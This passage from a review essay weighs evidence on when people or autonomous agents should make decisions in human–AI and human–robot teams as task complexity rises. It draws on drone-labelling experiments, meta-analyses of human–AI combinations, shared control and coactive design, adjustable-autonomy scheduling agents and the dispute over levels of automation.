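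This is better evidence for giving agents more of the work than for letting them act without approval. The improvement came between levels 4 and 5, and at level 5 a person still has to approve every label. Moving to level 7, where the agent no longer needs approval, brought no further significant gain. At level 7, participants also left the largest share of the agents' labelling mistakes uncorrected, and they found fewer of the targets the drones had missed than when they did all the labelling themselves.

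The researchers removed six people as outliers because they trusted or distrusted the agents far more than average. Delegation may work worst for these people, so the results might look less favourable with them included.

Complexity did not vary, since every mission had four drones, a desert setting and the same mix of 11 friendly, 10 enemy and 3 neutral targets. The results agree with O'Neill and colleagues' review, which found that more agent autonomy usually helped, but they can't show whether more autonomy would have helped more with eight drones or less with two.

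### When a person improves on a machine

Neither experiment reported how well the machines would have done the whole task alone, which matters when deciding whether a person should keep the final say. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) gathered 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They calculated 370 effect sizes from these experiments using Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations.

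People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64). But on average they did worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The sign depended on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either (g = 0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same interface for several tasks and shows both patterns:

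| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. In more than 95 per cent of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Where the AI was better than people at the task, people seem to have overruled it too often when it was right.

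The case for delegation therefore depends on whether rising complexity turns tasks that people do better into tasks that AI does better. If it does, giving a person the final say will tend to make results worse. If complexity has the opposite effect, human control becomes more valuable. Vaccaro and colleagues recorded eleven features of the experiments, including the type of task and the type of data, but not complexity, so their analysis does not show which happens more often.

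They did find that combinations did worse on choices between fixed options (g = −0.27) than on open-ended creative tasks (g = 0.19, not significantly different from zero). This difference doesn't measure the effect of complexity, because an open-ended task can be simpler than a fixed choice. Writing a short caption involves few parts, while choosing between two warehouse timetables may involve thousands.

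Average accuracy can also hide rare errors with severe consequences. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that people may still be worth including beside a more accurate AI if they catch such errors. The dispatcher might spoil several good timetables and still be worth keeping because she notices the one that sends a robot through a fire exit during an evacuation.

A later analysis found the same overall pattern for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read studies, and collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. People with AI again outperformed people alone (g = 0.53), but did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 effect sizes, because few studies had tested the AI alone.

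Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, which is a reason to delegate some parts completely instead of having a person check everything. The researchers treat this finding as exploratory because studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways, and because the earlier analysis found no significant effect. They checked only small samples of the agents' work. Neither analysis reports a comparison between simple and complex tasks.

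In *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) present a framework for complementarity, in which people and AI do better together than either would alone. They write that AI alone often excels at well-defined, highly structured tasks, and they expect the largest joint gains in complex, uncertain tasks where people and AI make different errors. That would favour full delegation for simple tasks and joint work for complex ones, which is closer to the Norwegian position than to the case for delegating more as complexity rises.

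Their source for the joint gains is the 2024 meta-analysis, which recorded neither complexity nor whether human and AI errors differed, so the idea is better treated as a hypothesis, although its reasoning is sound. Suppose a doctor and a program each classify 1,000 scans as healthy or diseased, and each gets 200 wrong. If they make the same mistakes, working together doesn't reduce errors. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on only 40 scans and they disagree on 320. A team that picks the right answer in three-quarters of the disagreements makes 120 errors instead of 200.

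The gain depends on knowing whether to believe the person or the machine when they disagree. A team that settles disagreements by tossing a coin gets 160 of them wrong and is back at 200 errors. Complexity may well make human and machine errors less alike, as Gonzalez and colleagues expect. But if it also makes the machine's errors harder for people to spot, the gain will shrink and may disappear.

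### Overload and novelty

The main objection to delegating more is that relieving overload in familiar situations is different from coping with new ones. The drones over the desert had to sort soldiers into three known categories. If a group of enemy soldiers had tried to surrender, the label "enemy" would have been correct but would have left out the most important fact. More drones could have labelled more soldiers, but that omission would have been no less likely.

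Gonzalez and colleagues warn that AI can fail silently and with high confidence in unfamiliar conditions. *Characterization of Indicators for Adaptive Human-Swarm Teaming* similarly describes swarms succeeding in dynamic and complex environments without human oversight as a reasonably distant prospect. This technology forecast needs checking against newer machines, including the AI agents of 2025 and 2026.

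Supporters of delegation can reply that complex situations are often familiar. The warehouse has 780 pairs of robots to keep apart every day, and engineers can test a program on months of such days. The objection applies only where complexity brings surprises.

They can also argue that a person needs spare attention to deal with a surprise. If a pipe bursts and floods two aisles, a dispatcher whose robots choose their own routes can concentrate on the flood, while one who is steering all forty by hand may not notice it. Gonzalez and colleagues themselves say that human vigilance declines under fatigue and mental load. In the virtual city, participants who handed over the scouting made better decisions about their own route, which is some evidence for this reply.

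But the freed attention helps only if people use it to watch for trouble, and in the desert missions they watched less reliably once the agents no longer needed their approval. Participants knew the agents would be wrong about one time in ten, and the mistakes were ordinary. An error that nobody had warned them about would presumably have been harder to catch.

None of these experiments introduced a new kind of event, so they can't show how far the reply succeeds. A better test would independently vary the number of robots and whether something unprecedented happens, such as the burst pipe, and run every combination with and without delegation. If the overload argument is right, delegation should help most with many robots, even when the pipe bursts, but if the objection is right, the burst pipe should eliminate the benefit regardless of the number of robots.

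## The case for designing cooperation instead of dividing control

Supporters of designing cooperation argue that a person can gain control without the machine losing any. The cases for human control and for delegation both treat control as a fixed quantity, so that whatever the machine gains, the person loses. Suppose the warehouse dispatcher's map shows where each robot is, and an update adds where each will go in the next minute. The robots still choose their own routes, but the dispatcher has more control because she can see two of them heading for the same lift and redirect one in time. Both can also lose control at once if the radio link fails, because she can't redirect the robots and they can't receive her warning that an aisle has closed.

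On this view, how well a team handles complexity depends less on who makes which decisions than on what the person and the machine can learn about each other and how they can act on it. Designers can choose among four main arrangements, which differ in how much is decided before the work starts.

### Four ways to arrange the work

The oldest arrangement is to give each subtask a fixed level of automation in advance. Stensrud and colleagues give the example of a fighter pilot and a drone, known as a loyal wingman, with five subtasks: supplying sensor data, updating target data, jamming, striking the missile sites and assessing the damage. The drone has wide discretion over sensor data because it may collect them as well as the fighter or better. The pilot stays in charge of target data and strikes because of the rules of engagement, which govern when a military force may attack. Stensrud and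 colleagues note that releasing a weapon may be easier for the drone than advanced jamming, so they leave strikes to the pilot because of responsibility, not difficulty.

Abbink and colleagues define shared control more narrowly than two parties acting on one task at once. Person and robot must interact "congruently in a perception-action cycle", which means that both sense and act together continuously, and the task must be a dynamic one that either could carry out alone under ideal circumstances. This excludes traded control. It also excludes warning lights and decision aids, which help a person perceive but do not act, and stability systems that make corrections too fast for any person. Shared control in this sense is therefore not an alternative to delegation when events move too fast for people to react.

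Abbink and colleagues add three axioms, which are guidelines for designers and not findings:

- Shared control should combine the efforts of person and robot so that each directly perceives how the other is changing its intended action, without having to wait and see how the vehicle responds.
- It improves safety most where conditions can change rapidly beyond what the robot's designers envisaged and the person's involvement has to adapt quickly. It improves performance most where human ability is the main limit and the robot makes up for it.
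- Researchers should test a human–robot system both inside and outside the conditions its designers had in mind.

Two ways for a driver and a computer to share steering show what the axiom about perception requires. In input mixing, the computer blends the driver's steering angle with its own and sends the result to the tyres. The driver can't feel what the computer contributed, and the computer has final control over the steering angle. In haptic shared control, a motor turns the steering wheel while the driver holds it, so she feels each correction as a force on her hands and can push back.

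People and machines can also share decisions. A wheelchair that takes commands from brain signals might choose the next turn together with its user. Abbink and colleagues say it must then announce its choice early enough for the user to overrule it.

Mixed initiative leaves more of the division open until the work is under way. Allen and colleagues described it in 1999 as a flexible strategy in which each party, human or computer, contributes what it does best at the most suitable time. Stensrud and colleagues apply their scheme to the wingman in steps of growing flexibility:

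- The system reports changes in the situation or the plan without waiting for anyone to ask, but does not coordinate what follows.
- It starts short exchanges with the pilot to clarify a point or obtain authorisation.
- It takes responsibility for certain subtasks, such as choosing routes, limiting radio emissions and arranging refuelling.
- Nobody has fixed responsibilities. The system monitors the task and considers factors such as workload and risk before it takes the initiative.

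Stensrud and colleagues point out that the pilot may depend on the wingman more under preset levels than under mixed initiative. If the plan makes the wingman responsible for jamming, the pilot has to keep checking that it is jamming. Under mixed initiative, the wingman might offer sensor data that the pilot is free to ignore.

Coactive design, which Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues developed, starts from the ways in which the parties depend on one another. Designers ask what person and machine need from each other in three respects:

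- Observability means that each can see the other's status and what it knows about the task and the surroundings.
- Predictability means that each can foresee the other's actions well enough to rely on them.
- Directability means that each can influence what the other does and accept influence in return.

In the warehouse, a designer might begin with the queue at the lift. The dispatcher needs to see how long the queue is, and the robots need data on which lorry leaves first. The dispatcher must also be able to predict which robot will go next and move another ahead of it. The designer would list these needs, a step Johnson and colleagues call interdependence analysis, before deciding what to automate.

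The method can produce roles that nobody would find by dividing up a mission in advance. Stensrud and colleagues imagine a wingman that follows a squadron of fighters through its usual attack on air defences, learns how the aircraft depend on one another and works out where it could help. It might then guard a valuable aircraft at the rear instead of scouting ahead.

### Matching the design to the environment

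In 2024, Stensrud and colleagues proposed a way to choose among these arrangements. They recommend preset levels where complexity and dynamics are low, and mixed initiative or coactive design where both are high. They don't treat shared control as a separate option.

The argument draws on research into how organisations coordinate. People can coordinate by plan, deciding beforehand who will do what, or by feedback, adjusting to one another as events unfold. A plan needs little communication once work begins, so it suits a predictable environment. But someone must define roles and abilities beforehand, which gets harder as a task involves more elements and relations between them. Each party's work also depends more on what the others are doing, so they need to communicate more during the task.

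Every arrangement has drawbacks. Preset levels require planning, and Stensrud and colleagues rate this effort as low to medium even in simple environments. With mixed initiative, the main drawback is the work of building interfaces through which person and machine can negotiate. When conditions change fast, the pilot has time only to set broad priorities, so the wingman needs more advanced technology. Coactive design is wasteful in a simple, stable environment because the team keeps working out things it could have settled once in a plan.

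Stensrud and colleagues conclude that a suitable design may keep a complex mission under control and on course even when the machine retains considerable authority. Under this proposal, the claim that people must take control as complexity rises means that the pilot must be better informed and better able to intervene, but need not make more of the decisions.

The support for this proposal is thin. It consists of theory, one hypothetical mission and workshops with military officers, and the researchers call their suggestions preliminary. The workshop results they present cover only fast-changing conditions, so the recommendation of preset levels for stable ones rests mainly on argument. The proposal calls for constant communication in conditions like those near enemy air defences, but in the researchers' own example, a wingman there may have to keep radio silence to avoid detection, and so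 follow instructions programmed before take-off.

Stensrud and colleagues propose testing their ideas with an experiment, mostly in simulation, that compares two architectures for the wingman's software. A deliberate architecture follows a plan worked out beforehand, such as a fixed search pattern, while a reactive one responds to new information as it arrives. The experiment would run each one in four environments that combine low or high complexity with low or high dynamics. The experimenters could raise complexity by adding undetected enemy units, and dynamics by making units appear and disappear more often.

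This gives eight conditions, or 24 if each is tested with preset levels, mixed initiative and coactive design. Researchers would need all 24 because Stensrud and colleagues expect the deliberate software to work best with preset levels and the reactive software with closer cooperation. If researchers tested only those pairings, they couldn't tell whether a better result came from the software or from how the pilot worked with it. They would also need to test the fighter without a wingman, a comparison Stensrud and colleagues suggest, and the wingman without a pilot.

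### Delegation that changes from moment to moment

A machine with adjustable autonomy varies its own authority as it works, handing some decisions to a person and taking others back. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes a system that ten members of a research group in California used from June to December 2000. Each had a software agent called Friday that rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and volunteered its user for presentations. Most often, Friday had to decide whether its user would reach a meeting on time. The user could usually judge this better than Friday but might not reply when asked, and waiting for an answer would keep the other attendees waiting too.

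The first version of Friday learned from its user's past answers when to decide alone and when to ask. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely for an answer. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday made the decision itself. One user's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. Another delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. A third volunteered its user for a talk he didn't want to give.

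These rules failed because they let Friday hand over a decision only once. If the user didn't answer, the decision went back to Friday, which still lacked the information it had asked for. The rules also didn't account for the inconvenience to the other people at the meeting.

Scerri and colleagues replaced them with strategies, which are planned sequences of handovers. Friday might ask the user, postpone the meeting once to buy time, ask again and only then decide. To compare strategies, they calculated the expected utility of each. In the simplest case, without a postponement, the formula is:

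EU = ∫ P(t) · (Q(t) − W(t)) dt

Here P(t) is the probability density of a decision at time t, Q(t) is the expected quality of a decision by whoever has control then, and W(t) is the penalty for keeping the team waiting until t.

Suppose a warehouse robot at a blocked aisle can ask the dispatcher for a route. A route she chooses is worth 10 points, and one the robot chooses is worth 6. She answers after one minute half the time and after 20 minutes the other half. The table shows the expected result of three strategies.

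| Cost of each minute's wait | Robot decides at once | Robot asks and waits | Robot asks, then decides after one minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 6.0 | 8.95 | 7.9 |
| 1 point | 6.0 | −0.5 | 7.0 |
| 3 points | 6.0 | −21.5 | 5.0 |

The dispatcher makes equally good decisions in every row, but the best strategy changes from waiting for her, to giving her one minute, to not asking at all. Delegating to the robot can be the better choice even where the dispatcher is still the better judge, if complexity makes delays more harmful because more robots queue behind the blocked one. Asking her is better if complexity mainly makes the robot's decisions worse.

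When Scerri and colleagues varied the penalty for rescheduling a meeting in their calculations, Friday consulted its user most often at intermediate penalties, so its need for the user did not grow steadily with the stakes. When the penalty was small, mistakes mattered little and Friday could act alone. When it was very large, Friday could confidently leave the meeting time unchanged.

With the new method, the agents monitored meetings around the clock and repeated none of the earlier serious mistakes. The evidence is a before-and-after comparison within the researchers' own group, not a controlled trial. People also adapted to the agents, and some came to meetings a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

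The same system offers some evidence for preset arrangements in stable conditions. Its software agents also ran auctions to choose speakers, and the pattern of bids changed little from one auction to the next. Scerri and colleagues replaced the general decision program for auctions with three lines of code that always followed one strategy. When tested on the logs of three past auctions, the simple version closed the bidding at nearly the same times as the complicated one.

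More recent work uses machine learning to decide who should act. *Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2024) describes a program trained to switch control between two drivers at a simulated crossroads. The program stepped in only when the car went too fast or came too close to another vehicle, and even then it could keep the same driver. During training it lost 5 points for a speed violation, 20 for getting too close and 75 for a collision, so it learned to tolerate small faults to avoid serious ones.

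The manager helped most when both drivers had weaknesses. In one test, the "human" driver saw badly in the dark and the AI driver tended to overlook cars of a certain colour. The managed pair completed over 54 per cent more right turns and over 175 per cent more left turns than the better driver alone. When one driver made no errors, the manager learned to rely on that driver.

But both drivers were programs, and the simulation was two-dimensional. Unlike a program, a person who has been looking elsewhere must work out what is happening on the road before taking over. Fuchs and colleagues call for tests with real users. Their manager is also a form of traded control, since only one driver acts at a time. The simulation shows how much a team could gain from well-timed handovers, but the drivers never learn to observe or predict each other.

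### The dispute over levels of automation

Of the four arrangements, fixed levels have attracted the sharpest criticism. The engineer David Kaber defended them in a 2018 position paper. Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that researchers should consider abandoning them. By their account, Kaber conceded that experiments on levels give conflicting results, but he considered the scales handy and the best that researchers could offer designers until someone found a replacement. He wanted to refine them and collect better data.

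Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that refinement would help. They re-examined a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which combined 18 experiments and found consistent effects of automation on performance, workload and awareness. Only four of the 18 used participants other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning compared these four with their own experiment on licensed nuclear operators. A higher level of automation was associated with worse routine performance in one of the five studies, better routine performance in another, and no difference in the remaining three.

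Jamieson and Skraaning accept that levels may predict performance in simple work, but they consider complex systems different in kind. This fits the Norwegian proposal to keep preset levels for simple conditions. However, five studies are limited evidence for that distinction, and "no relation" here means no statistically significant difference. A small experiment can easily miss a real effect. The five studies also differed from the rest in who took part, not only in how complex the work was. Jamieson and Skraaning themselves have doubts about the ranking method they borrowed from the meta-analysis.

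Experience in two industries also supports this case. Several airlines wrote policies that ranked cockpit automation in strict levels. But pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions on and off separately, in combinations that fit no single order. The airlines dropped the ranking and let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop for oil-drilling engineers, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels of automation useful for designing drilling systems, and nobody said yes.

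Levels of automation also leave out questions that designers face. When Jamieson and others planned a highly automated nuclear plant, they had to decide whether operators should deal with many automated agents or with one that represented them all, and whether one crew member should handle that dialogue or everyone should hear it. Research on levels gave them no useful guidance. Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich, writing in the same journal issue, urged designers to move from levels to interdependencies, the starting point of coactive design.

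Kaber has a point that a flawed tool may be better than none, and his critics offer no replacement that predicts performance more accurately. They answer that a theory can be wrong even if no one has a better one. But a scale that predicts poorly can still be useful for description. *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) proposes six levels for satellites, mainly to help engineers communicate with lawmakers, officials and the public. A legislator can use such a scale to see whether a satellite needs approval from the ground before it acts, even if the scale doesn't predict whether that approval will improve the result.

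Baker and Phillips also observe that none of the scales they reviewed explicitly includes complexity, and they leave it out of their own for now. They expect the system, its environment and its tasks all to become more complex at higher levels of autonomy. This reverses the pattern Stensrud and colleagues describe, apparently because the satellite levels grade what a machine can do alone. A highly capable satellite can take on a complex mission, whether or not its operators should let it.

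### What cooperation costs

The most serious objection to close cooperation is that it takes time and attention, which are scarcest in complex conditions. Suppose each of the forty warehouse robots consults the dispatcher once every ten minutes, and each exchange takes her five seconds. She would spend 20 minutes of every hour answering them. If a busier warehouse made the robots consult her three times as often, the consultations would fill the whole hour, and she would be as overloaded as if she were steering the robots herself.

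Stensrud and colleagues acknowledge that mixed initiative and coactive design may at first be too reactive for time-critical tasks, and they suggest measuring how much of the pilot's attention a wingman consumes. They propose combining arrangements, so that a team could keep a preset plan for the parts of a mission it can foresee and negotiate only the rest.

Better design can also make cooperation take less effort. A driver who feels a gentle pull on the steering wheel doesn't have to read a message or answer a question. This works well for steering, but Abbink and colleagues noted that nobody yet knew how to convey more detailed messages about plans through touch. They also warned that people can come to depend on such guidance and lose the skill it supports.

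Abbink and colleagues prefer traded control when a system can reliably detect when it needs a person and give her enough time to respond, because she can safely attend to something else until then. Shared control requires her attention throughout, but they expect it to be worthwhile where the machine's limits change quickly and unpredictably.

In 2018, Abbink and colleagues admitted that solid evidence for this advantage was lacking. Researchers had usually compared shared control with a person working unaided, and seldom with traded control. The Minneapolis road study did compare shared and traded control, but its main finding was about which system drivers preferred. Abbink and colleagues also mentioned a few then-recent studies that had tested shared control outside its design limits.

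Research has grown quickly since. *Shared Control/Autonomy*, by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, reviewed 195 papers that appeared in three robotics publications between 2020 and 2024. It classified 12 of the methods as traded control. Forty-one papers had fewer than two participants, usually because the researchers had run no user study or had only demonstrated the system themselves. Among studies with more than two participants, the median was ten.

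These counts suggest that a fair comparison of shared and traded control would be hard to assemble from this literature, though they don't show how many studies compared the two or which performed better. Hagenow and colleagues found no common benchmarks, and many papers used measures specific to a single task. An experiment with ten people can reliably detect only a large difference between two designs, and it would need considerably more participants to test whether that difference grows as the environment becomes more complex.

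## How complexity affects all-human and mixed teams

Stensrud and colleagues claim that greater complexity impairs both all-human teams and mixed teams of people and machines. Even if that is true, a designer choosing who should make the decisions would also need to know whose performance falls further and what a person's time costs.

A small calculation shows what the evidence would have to contain. Let a wrong decision cost L, and let the time a person spends on each decision cost c. The machine errs with probability p₁ and the person with probability p₂. Control should pass to the person only if the machine's expected loss is greater than the person's expected loss plus the cost of her time:

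p₁ · L > p₂ · L + c

Suppose a wrong route in the warehouse costs 100 and the dispatcher's time costs 1 per decision. The table compares one simple case with two complex ones.

| Case | Machine's error rate | Dispatcher's error rate | Loss if the machine decides | Loss if the dispatcher decides | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 2% | 3% | 2 | 4 | Machine |
| Complex, A | 20% | 12% | 20 | 13 | Dispatcher |
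| Complex, B | 10% | 15% | 10 | 16 | Machine |

The numbers are invented. In both complex cases, the machine and the dispatcher each make at least four times as many mistakes as in the simple one, so a study that reported only that performance declined would not distinguish A from B. But the dispatcher should take over in case A, while doing so in case B would raise the expected loss from 10 to 16.

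Dividing both sides by L shows that the person should take over when the machine's error rate exceeds hers by more than c/L, which is one percentage point here. If a wrong route cost only 10, the threshold would be ten points, and the machine should keep control even in case A, where its error rate is eight points higher than hers. The cost of human time may also rise with complexity. If the dispatcher took so long over each decision in case A that her time cost more than 8, the machine would again be the better choice.

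The rule depends on the difference between the error rates, not their ratio. If complexity doubles the dispatcher's error rate from 3 to 6 per cent and the machine's from 5 to 10, the ratio stays the same, but the machine's disadvantage grows from two percentage points to four.

To find out which case applies, researchers have to vary complexity and team type in the same experiment and check whether the performance gap between all-human and mixed teams changes. Statisticians call such a change an interaction. Separate findings that complexity lowers performance and that all-human teams outperform mixed ones don't show whether the gap widens, shrinks or stays the same as complexity rises. If separate teams work at each of two levels of complexity, detecting a change in the gap takes about four times as many teams as detecting an average gap of the same size.

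Even a widening gap between all-human and mixed teams would be only indirect evidence about control, because an all-human team usually has another person in the role that the agent fills in a mixed team. If the all-human team does better in a crowded warehouse, the company has a reason to hire a second dispatcher, but not necessarily to have its only dispatcher take over the agent's decisions on top of her own. Experiments that keep the people the same and vary how much the agent may decide test the question more directly, provided they also vary complexity.

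### The review behind the claim

For their claim about performance, Stensrud and colleagues cite *Human–Autonomy Teaming: A Review and Analysis of the Empirical Literature* by O'Neill, McNeese and colleagues (2022). The reviewers looked for experiments in which at least one person and one agent worked interdependently towards a common goal. The agent had to reach at least level 5 of the automation scale, at which a person still approves each action. They found 76 articles in searches that ended in May 2020, so the agents predate today's language-model systems.

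All 76 articles describe simulations. The reviewers would have accepted field studies, but none met their criteria. They excluded studies of physical robots because a robot's physical presence may change how people respond to it. Of the 76 articles, 57 involve military or emergency tasks, such as identifying targets and defending territory, and 17 involve tasks such as farming, space exploration and factory production.

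Most of the teams were very small. In 65 articles there was one agent, and in 45 of these it worked with one person. Only seven articles had several agents, so the review contains little evidence about settings such as a warehouse with forty robots.

Many of the 76 articles used one of two simulations. Eighteen used a drone control station where a pilot, a navigator and a photographer work together to photograph targets. Fifteen used a simulation of reconnaissance with unmanned vehicles. One version of it included RoboLeader, an agent that suggests new routes for a convoy and carries them out if its human teammate approves. The reviewers also counted papers from the same laboratory separately if they analysed different variables, even if the data appeared to be the same, so the 76 articles represent fewer than 76 independent experiments.

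O'Neill and colleagues gave each task one point for each of these four features it had: a time limit, interdependence between team members, more than one goal, and more than one step. Nine articles scored 1, which the reviewers called low difficulty. Another 45 scored 2 or 3, 19 scored 4, and three contained too little information to classify.

This score doesn't measure environmental complexity. A warehouse with two robots and a warehouse with forty would both score 4 if each team had a deadline, several goals and steps, and members who depended on one another. Adding a deadline would raise the score even if the warehouse stayed the same.

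The score also combines features that may have opposite effects. It counts interdependence as a source of difficulty, but the reviewers found that it generally helped mixed teams. In experiments with a naval defence game, people felt more positive and their teams performed better when person and agent had to rely on each other. These experiments were short and all came from one research group, but they are enough to make a total score hard to interpret. A team might do better on a task that scores 3 than on one that scores 2 because the extra point came from interdependence.

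The reviewers used the scores to describe their sample and based their conclusion about the effects of difficulty on the few experiments that varied it directly. On harder tasks in these experiments, mixed teams performed worse, switched between tasks more often and had a heavier workload. Time pressure also lowered performance, and on difficult tasks people communicated less because they had no time.

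For these effects, O'Neill and colleagues cite studies by Fan and colleagues and by Wright and Kaber. They extend the point to all-human teams only by remarking that the findings are not unique to mixed teams, and they give Bowers and colleagues (1998) as an example. Harder tasks can be expected to make teams perform worse, so complexity probably impairs both kinds of team. But this evidence is about task difficulty, and most of it doesn't compare how much performance declines in each kind of team.

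The reviewers expected that agents might be particularly useful on difficult tasks but found no support for this. They suggest that designers may not have built the agents well for their tasks, and they leave open whether agents would help more with complex tasks in settings outside their sample. An agent that can do only simple work will add little to a team on a hard mission, so a better agent might change the result even if the mission stayed the same.

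### More autonomous agents and fewer human teammates

O'Neill and colleagues also report that giving an agent more autonomy usually improved a mixed team, yet all-human teams almost always outperformed mixed ones.

In 15 articles that varied the agent's autonomy, more autonomous agents were generally associated with better performance, stronger coordination and a lighter workload for people. In 11 of these, the more autonomous agent took on more tasks, so the reviewers thought the benefits might not be surprising. In some other experiments, people preferred agents that contributed moderately to decisions over those that contributed very little or a great deal.

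The benefits also varied with spatial ability. People with low ability gained the most in performance, while those with high ability became less aware of the situation as the agent did more. A study whose participants mostly have poor spatial skills could therefore make delegation look better than it would be for experienced pilots.

Later research is less favourable to autonomy. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, the 2026 review of research on people who work with AI, finds that greater autonomy can help or harm, depending on how people and AI share control, how smoothly responsibility shifts between them, and whether people stay aware of the work and feel that it is legitimately theirs.

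Comparisons between all-human and mixed teams often placed an agent in a role designed for a person. In the drone simulation, for example, the three members had to tell one another about targets, altitude, airspeed and the quality of each photograph. People tended to send this information before anyone asked for it. Mixed teams made more repeated requests and gave fewer updates. There was about twice as much communication when people worked with a person as when they worked with an agent.

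These findings are compatible, because giving an agent more tasks can improve a mixed team even if a second person would improve it more. They also don't show how complexity affects the teams, since a human team that does better on average could have its largest advantage on easy missions, hard missions or neither.

Complexity may affect mixed teams through the agent's reliability. O'Neill and colleagues cite an experiment by Hillesheim and Rusnock (2016) in which human teams outperformed mixed teams when the agent was less reliable. If greater complexity makes an agent less reliable, it should also make mixed teams fall further behind. This is only an inference, because an agent could stay reliable in a complex setting, such as a crowded but well-monitored warehouse.

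The effect of an agent's unreliability also depends on what people know about it. In a study by Chen and Barnes (2012), people performed better with an unreliable agent when they knew it was unreliable. A dispatcher who knows that the routing program is bad at predicting queues for the lift can check the routes that use the lift and leave the rest alone. The same error rate would do more harm if she didn't know where errors were likely.

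### The experiments on difficulty

*Human-Agent Collaboration for Time Stressed Multi-Context Decision Making* (Fan, McNeese and colleagues, 2010) provides the review's most relevant evidence, because it compared all-human and mixed teams while varying the complexity of the task. The study used military command teams that dealt with roadside bombs, crowds and insurgents in a simulated city. It also varied how often the teams had to switch between humanitarian, peacekeeping and combat missions.

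Each team had two jobs. The intelligence job was to read incoming reports, look up missing facts in a database and warn the operations side about threats. The operations job was to decide which threat to deal with and which units to send. The participants were students in a US Army officer training programme. Ten teams each had two people, and another ten each had one person and two software agents, which acted as teammates and decision aids.

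The agents used a model of decision-making in which experts under time pressure recognise that a situation resembles one they have met before and reuse an action that worked. The software therefore stored past situations with what should happen next and what to do about it. For example, if two crowds came close together, an agent predicted that they would move closer still and raised an alert. It stopped that response if they moved apart instead.

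This design gives software an advantage when a team has to switch between missions. An agent can save its place in one kind of problem and restore it later, whereas a person has to remember where she was. *Extending the Recognition-Primed Decision Model to Support Human-Agent Collaboration*, by Fan, Sun and colleagues, reports an earlier experiment with the same software, which tested teams at different tempos but did not show how well they would handle several kinds of mission at once.

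In their discussion of team composition, O'Neill and colleagues list the 2010 study as an exception in which mixed teams performed better than human teams, probably because the mixed teams managed their workload more efficiently. They also say, in their discussion of autonomy, that increases in difficulty affected human teams less than mixed teams.

Both statements can be true. If human teams scored 60 on the easier task and 55 on the harder one, while mixed teams scored 80 and 65, the mixed teams would be better both times, even though they lost 15 points and the human teams only five. A commander should then pick the mixed team for either task. The steeper decline would still be a warning, because another increase in difficulty with the same effects would bring both teams down to 50. An experiment with only two levels of difficulty can't show whether mixed teams would eventually fall behind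 human teams.

Fan and colleagues' main conclusion supports the first statement. They found that the agents could significantly improve command teams' performance under varying time stress. They don't list a steeper decline among their main findings, so O'Neill and colleagues' remark is weak support for the view that difficulty widens the gap to the disadvantage of mixed teams. If the remark is correct, mixed teams' advantage shrinks as difficulty increases.

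The mixed teams had one person instead of two, but three members in total, and part of the software's job was to advise that person. We therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from replacing a teammate and how much from adding an adviser. A team of two people with the same decision aid might have done better than either kind of team.

The missions also suited software because both jobs had explicit instructions. The intelligence job was to follow set rules, for example alerting the operations side whenever a crowd grew or an insurgent approached a school. The operations job was to deal with more serious threats first and preferably send nearby free units. Even when a team had many threats to track, all of them could be of kinds the designers had described, so the results are better evidence about how teams handle many threats than about how they handle new kinds.

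*Effects of Automation of Information-Processing Functions on Teamwork* (Wright and Kaber, 2005) bears more directly on delegation. Pairs of people carried out a simulated defence mission at two levels of difficulty, with software that helped them acquire information, analyse it or select decisions. Automating decision selection made teams more effective when the task was easier, though it also increased their workload. Automating information analysis improved their coordination.

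This pattern fits the claim that people may delegate more decisions in simple conditions, and the advice to automate other stages of a task before the decision itself. However, the benefit of automating decisions disappearing on the harder task doesn't mean that automation did harm. If a team does equally well with and without automated decisions, the choice depends on other factors, such as workload. The result would support human control on performance grounds only if the teams did better on the difficult missions when they made the decisions themselves.

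Wright and Kaber's software also dates from when automated decision-making was much more limited. The finding shows that complexity can remove the advantage of a particular decision aid, but it can't be used to set a level of complexity at which people should take over from machines in general.

### More balls, irregular arrivals and robot navigators

Later experiments varied the demands on teams in other ways. In *Human Performance in Competitive and Collaborative Human–Machine Teams*, Bennett, Hedley and colleagues (2023) used an arcade-style game in which two players move paddles to stop balls from reaching the bottom of the screen. Their analysis covered 63 pairs of people and 288 pairs of a person and a machine. Every pair played at four levels of workload, each with more balls than the last. In separate blocks, players had to collaborate, compete or work independently.

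The game matches an element-counting definition of complexity more closely than O'Neill and colleagues' score does. But each extra ball also adds work, whereas Stensrud and colleagues hold the amount of work constant. The researchers could have done the same by adding balls that the players had to avoid or ignore, without changing the number to catch.

Bennett and colleagues compared each pair's performance with the performance expected if its two members didn't affect each other. This comparison can reveal wasted effort even when a pair outperforms either player alone. Suppose each player alone would catch 70 balls out of 100. If their misses were independent, both would miss only nine, so together they would catch 91. A pair that catches 85 has done better than either player alone but has caught six fewer than expected, perhaps because both players sometimes chased the same ball.

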